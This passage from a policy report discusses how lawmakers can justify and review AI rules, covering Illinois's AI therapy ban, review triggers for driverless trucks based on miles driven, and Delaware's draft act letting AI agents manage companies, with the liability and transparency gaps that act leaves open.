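Legislators can also state a law's factual premise in its text. Illinois's purpose clause is too vague, because no finding could show that AI had stopped being "unregulated". Legislators could instead write that the ban rests on evidence that people who use AI therapy without supervision come to serious harm more often than people who see a licensed therapist. Judges and reviewers would then know what evidence to look for. The main weakness is that legislators may state the most respectable premise and leave out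 their wish to protect jobs.

A third method is to review the rule once there is enough data. AB 316 would have required a report on autonomous trucks by 2029 or after five years of testing, whichever came later. But the amount of evidence available by then would depend on how far the trucks had driven. Large trucks in the United States are in about 1.7 fatal crashes per 100 million miles, so a driverless fleet would need to drive about 175 million miles without a fatal crash to show with 95% confidence that its rate is lower. At 150,000 miles a year each, 100 trucks would take almost 12 years to drive that far, and 2,000 trucks would take about seven months. A law could instead require a review once companies had driven that distance.

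Unlike a sunset clause, this trigger would not end a protection by accident. But it would fail if every truck in the state still had to carry an operator, because miles driven with an operator wouldn't show how trucks perform without one. The law would have to count miles from other states, such as Texas, or allow a trial without operators.

Legislators can combine these methods, using a stated premise to identify the harm, a performance standard to measure it and a trigger to require a review. The methods don't suit a rule that gives people a human decision for its own sake. If legislators want that, they should say so, because otherwise opponents can reasonably treat the rule as obsolete once the software is more accurate than a person.

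### A company run by AI

*Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test* (Quinn, 2026) describes Andon Market, a shop in San Francisco where an AI agent called Luna sets prices and hires staff. From July 2027, Luna's owners would presumably need a person to corroborate its decision before it dismissed anyone. Delaware, by contrast, is considering a law that would recognise an AI agent as a company's manager.

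The Delaware House of Representatives' *Artificial Intelligence Company Act* (2026), a draft dated 2 June, would allow such companies in a 30-month sandbox. Each would have a single member, roughly an owner, which must be a legal entity such as a company. The application must name a human as the point of contact with the state, a much smaller job than managing the business. The member must show that the company has enough capital and that it can shut the AI agent down. Criminal and consumer protection laws would still apply, and an agency could refuse to waive any rule it enforces, as in Utah's sandbox.

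Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez (2026), in *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents*, argue that giving an AI a legal identity creates a clear target for lawsuits. Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez is Delaware's Secretary of State, and John Nay runs Norm Ai, which leads the partnership developing the scheme. Under the plan, the company's owner, called its member, would not have to pay its debts unless the member had underfunded the company or used it for fraud or a deliberate violation of law. If officials accepted $200,000 as enough capital and the AI then caused $1 million of losses, customers could be left $800,000 short. Ordinary companies also protect their owners, but a human manager can be personally liable for wrongdoing, while an AI agent has no money of its own to pay with. Compulsory insurance would cover some of the shortfall.

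Under the draft, many of the records that companies give regulators would also be exempt from public information requests, Quinn reports. That would make it harder for outsiders to check whether the experiment had worked. In October the chairman of the US House Oversight Committee asked Delaware's governor for documents about the plan, according to TechSpot's *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies* (2026). By 19 November nobody had introduced the bill.

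Delaware has been stricter about health care. A law in force since April 2026 bars nonhuman entities, including AI agents, from being licensed as nurses or physicians, according to Morrison Foerster. If the company bill passed, an AI could run a Delaware business but not work as a nurse in the state. Treating the two differently is reasonable where money can make up for a company's mistakes, but an AI-run company could also sell something that injures people.
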